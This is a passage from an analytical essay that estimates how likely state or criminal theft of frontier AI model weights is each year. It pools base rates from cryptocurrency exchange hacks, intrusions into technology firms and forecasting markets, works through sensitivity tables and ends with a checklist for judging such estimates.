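The limit also depends on every theft becoming public. If only half do, it doubles to about 28 per cent. If fewer than about 14 per cent do, there is no limit. For example, if only one in ten thefts became public and thieves robbed every developer every year, there would still be a 12 per cent chance (0.9 to the 20th power) that no theft became public. A rate that low is plausible given what RAND's experts said about state attacks.

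Data from earlier years may also be of little use. If states became seriously interested in weights only in 2025, the record contains ten relevant developer-years. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 30 per cent per developer-year, even if every theft became public.

Opinions differ on whether good defences explain the lack of known thefts. The think tank CNAS (2026) wrote in June that American companies had invested heavily in protecting their weights. Participants in a January workshop summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) worried that many developers' security was closer to that of a university or a start-up. Both could be true if companies started with weak security and spent a lot on improving it. But the participants also worried about undetected compromises, which would make the lack of known thefts much less reassuring.

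In August, Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* described a flaw that exposed the hidden reasoning of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers had reported it in May, but the companies hadn't fixed it. The flaw didn't expose weights, but Transformer quotes Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who said that keeping states from stealing weights would take "extreme" measures that seemed incompatible for now with developing AI quickly.

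### Published forecasts

Forecasts are hard to compare because they cover different events, periods and groups of companies. The table converts three of them to a yearly chance for one developer, assuming that the rate is constant and that each developer's risk is independent of the others'.

| Forecast | Event | Stated chance | Yearly chance per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2022 | A leak or hack makes one Meta model public within eight months | 1% | 1.5% |
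| Poll of security professionals, by April 2025 | A state steals a frontier American model before 2030 | "Strong consensus", taken here as 80% to 90% | 7% to 9% |
| Manifold, May 2026 | One of four companies announces the theft of its weights within seven months | 41% | 20% |

The lowest estimate, 1 per cent, comes from the 57 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022). The weights weren't made public, but one correct forecast is little evidence that the estimate was accurate. About two months after the question closed, someone leaked the weights of Meta's next major model, LLaMA.

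The poll comes from Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027. Dean's text describes the result without giving a percentage, so the conversion is a guess. The share of experts who agree also isn't the probability of a theft. If 90 per cent of them think a theft is more likely than not, each of those could still put the chance at 60 per cent.

In Dean's own scenario, China steals the most advanced American model in early 2027. The scenario is only one possible course of events, so it can't be used as a probability, but some of its assumptions are useful. Dean expected American developers to reach about level 3 on RAND's scale in 2026, which is close to what the *Financial Times* reported in December. Dean also assumes that about five in every 1,000 staff with access to a leading American developer's secrets are passing them to China, roughly the share of spies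 in the Manhattan Project. The large cryptocurrency thefts include almost no comparable cases, because the employees who let the hackers in had been deceived.

The highest figure comes from Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights…*, a prediction market that uses play money. It covers thefts from Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whether by criminals or states. A late announcement of an older theft would count if the theft happened after the market opened, so the conversion to a yearly rate is probably too high. With 36 traders, the market was also easy to move, and a single bet of 78 units of play money pushed the price from about 43 to 40 per cent. None of the four companies seems to have made such an announcement by early December.

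The smaller forecasting questions have too few participants to be useful yet. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, which covers stolen or leaked weights before 2030, had only six forecasters, and another Manifold market, *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights*, had three traders.

### Two ways to combine the evidence

One way to estimate the risk of weight theft is to multiply the attempt rate by the probability that an attempt succeeds. If there were an average of two serious campaigns a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, there would be an average of 0.1 thefts a year, or about a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one theft in a given year.

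An estimator can calculate the probability that an attack succeeds by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives such probabilities for a ransomware attack. Its most likely values include 60 per cent for getting in, 65 per cent for moving to other machines and 85 per cent for getting data out. Multiplying the values for all eight uncertain steps up to that point gives 8 per cent. Ransomware gangs are less capable than leading states and usually choose easier targets than a frontier developer, so this figure doesn't apply directly to weight theft.

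The same study shows how a chain of steps can produce a misleading range. It gives a low and a high value for each of eight steps. Multiplying the low values gives 0.2 per cent, and multiplying the high values gives 47 per cent. But each low value is supposed to have only a 5 per cent chance of being too high, so it is extremely unlikely that all eight are too high at once unless the errors have a common cause.

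The other way is to make several separate estimates and pool them. A good method for small probabilities is to take the geometric mean of their odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 20 per cent is odds of 0.25. To pool n estimates, you multiply their odds together, take the nth root, and convert the result back into a probability.

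Suppose, again only as an illustration, that three estimates are 3, 10 and 20 per cent a year. Their odds are 0.031, 0.111 and 0.25. The cube root of the product of these odds is 0.095, which corresponds to a probability of 8.7 per cent. If five developers each face that risk, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 37 per cent if the thefts are independent, and lower if the developers share suppliers.

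A plain average of the three would be 11 per cent. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) uses plain averages of experts' estimates, along with a statistical model that gives less weight to estimates on which the experts disagree. Changing one estimate from 1 to 0.1 per cent greatly lowers the geometric mean of odds but barely affects a plain average. One overconfident estimate can therefore distort the geometric mean. Adding a fourth estimate of 0.01 per cent cuts the pooled figure from 8.7 to 1.7 per cent, while the plain average falls only to about 8 per cent. Anyone who submits a figure that close to zero should have to justify it.

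Pooling also works badly when the estimates repeat each other. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes prompts for a language model to answer as different experts, with a warning that it has been overconfident in the past. Such answers may be useful, but ten answers from one model shouldn't count as estimates from ten separate forecasters.

### Results with the researched values

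The multiplied estimate starts from the exchanges' rate of 3.5 thefts per 100 firm-years, which is equivalent to a yearly probability of 3.4 per cent. The middle case halves this rate, on the assumption that half of the thieves who reach the weights get them out, and makes no adjustment for differences in attempts, skill or defences. The result is 1.75 thefts per 100 developer-years, or a yearly probability of 1.7 per cent.

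The pooled estimate gives equal weight to four figures:

1. The cryptocurrency record, after those adjustments, gives 1.7 per cent.
2. Intrusions into large technology firms give 4.9 per cent. Assuming that half of such thefts become public doubles the rate, and assuming that half of the thieves could have got something as large as a model out halves it again.
3. AI developers' own record also gives 4.9 per cent. If half of thefts become public, 20 developer-years are worth ten, and the usual method adds half a theft to the count of zero. Almost all of this figure comes from that added half.
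4. Forecasts give 9 per cent, the top of the range from Dean's poll and well below Manifold's figure.

The pooled estimate is a 4.4 per cent chance of theft per developer per year. For five independent developers, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 20 per cent on that estimate and 8 per cent on the multiplied estimate.

The next table changes one input at a time. The values for file size, skill, defences and the share of thefts that become public are all judgements.

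| Input | Values tried (middle value in the centre) | Multiplied estimate (middle 1.7%) | Pooled estimate (middle 4.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious campaigns, relative to a large exchange | 0.1, 1, 3 | 0.2% to 5.1% | 2.5% to 5.8% |
| Chance of getting the file out after reaching it | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.3% to 3.1% | 2.0% to 5.9% |
| Thefts per 100 firm-years at large exchanges | 1.1, 3.5, 7.0 | 0.5% to 3.4% | 3.3% to 5.2% |
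| Multiplier for the attacker's skill | 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.9% to 3.4% | 3.7% to 5.2% |
| Multiplier for the developer's defences | 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.9% to 3.4% | 3.7% to 5.2% |
| Share of thefts that become public | All, half, one in ten | No effect | 3.1% to 9.8% |
| Forecasts | 1.5%, 9%, 20% | No effect | 2.8% to 5.5% |

The attempt rate changes the multiplied estimate most, by a factor of almost 30, and has the least public evidence of any input. Even the number of operations that states can run is unclear. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but Dean's version of the same scale puts the number at more than 100 worldwide.

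Repeated attempts can also defeat a good defence. Dean defines a level 4 developer as one with a 95 per cent chance of stopping a standard state operation that tries to take its weights in under two months. A developer that only just met that standard and faced five independent operations of this kind in a year would have a 23 per cent chance of losing its weights that year.

The share of thefts that become public affects the pooled estimate most, because two of the four figures depend on it. The rate of theft at exchanges matters less, so there is little to gain from debating whether to count one more exchange theft.

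The multiplied estimate is 0.003 per cent with all five inputs at their low values and 53 per cent with all five at their high values. If each input's range has about a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the combined range is roughly 0.1 to 9 per cent, which includes the pooled figure of 4.4 per cent. A few per cent a year per developer is therefore a reasonable estimate, but it is too uncertain to give to a decimal place in a policy paper.

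### How much weight the cryptocurrency record deserves

One argument for anchoring on the exchanges is that nearly every large theft from them becomes known, which isn't true of successes in the other three sources. Intrusions into technology firms come to light by luck, and forecasters may be repeating each other. Counting real thefts also guards against wishful thinking about security. A nearly clean record is weak evidence of security, since the largest exchanges had one at the end of 2024, shortly before North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit in February 2025.

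The exchange thefts may understate the danger to model weights, because they used only a few of the possible methods. The RAND report that the security company Irregular helped write identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The exchange thefts don't show how well a developer could stop someone who bribes an engineer or walks out with a drive.

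The case for giving the record little weight is that the estimate depends more on the adjustments than on the record itself. The starting rate is based on three thefts, and the attempt rate alone can change the result far more than those thefts can. The motives also differ. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights*, argues that a state such as Russia generally couldn't make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the hardware to compete with OpenAI on price. A record of thefts for money may therefore be of very little use in predicting how often states will try to steal weights.

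The second argument is right about attempts, but it doesn't refute the evidence about success. Whatever the thieves wanted, the Binance and Bybit thefts give good reason to doubt that an attempt against a developer with similar controls would have a near-zero chance of success.

The weight given to the cryptocurrency record changes the estimate less than either side might expect. The pooled estimate above, 4.4 per cent, gives the record a quarter of the weight. Raising that to half lowers the estimate to 3.2 per cent, cutting it to a tenth raises the estimate to 5.3 per cent, and leaving the record out gives 6.0 per cent. Once adjusted, the cryptocurrency record gives the lowest of the four figures, although people usually cite the Binance theft to argue that model weights are in danger.

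Better evidence about attempts to steal weights would do more to improve the estimate. If several AI developers published how many serious state campaigns they had detected in a year and how far each one got, analysts could use those counts instead of an assumed attempt rate and rely much less on data from cryptocurrency exchanges.

### A checklist for judging an estimate

1. Find out exactly what the estimate covers: one developer or all of them, one year or several, states or any thief. In the illustration above, 8.7 per cent and 37 per cent are the same forecast.
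2. Check that it means a copied model. Distillation, a stolen login and an intrusion into a company's email are different events.
3. If it starts from a base rate, look for the number of firm-years as well as the number of thefts, and ask whether someone chose the class of firms after seeing a famous theft.
4. If it relies on a clean record, ask how many developer-years that record covers and what share of thefts would have become public.
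5. Look for an explicit attempt rate. An estimate that discusses only defences has assumed one without saying so.
6. Look for adjustments that count the same thing twice, such as China's skill and the developer's inability to stop China.
7. Ask whether reaching the weights and getting them out have separate probabilities, and what limit on outbound data the second one assumes.
8. If the estimate covers several developers, check whether it allows for shared suppliers.
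9. If it pools opinions, check whether they come from different people with different evidence, and whether a single figure near zero has dragged the result down.
10. Change the most doubtful input to another plausible value and recalculate. If the answer moves tenfold, use the range and ignore the headline figure.
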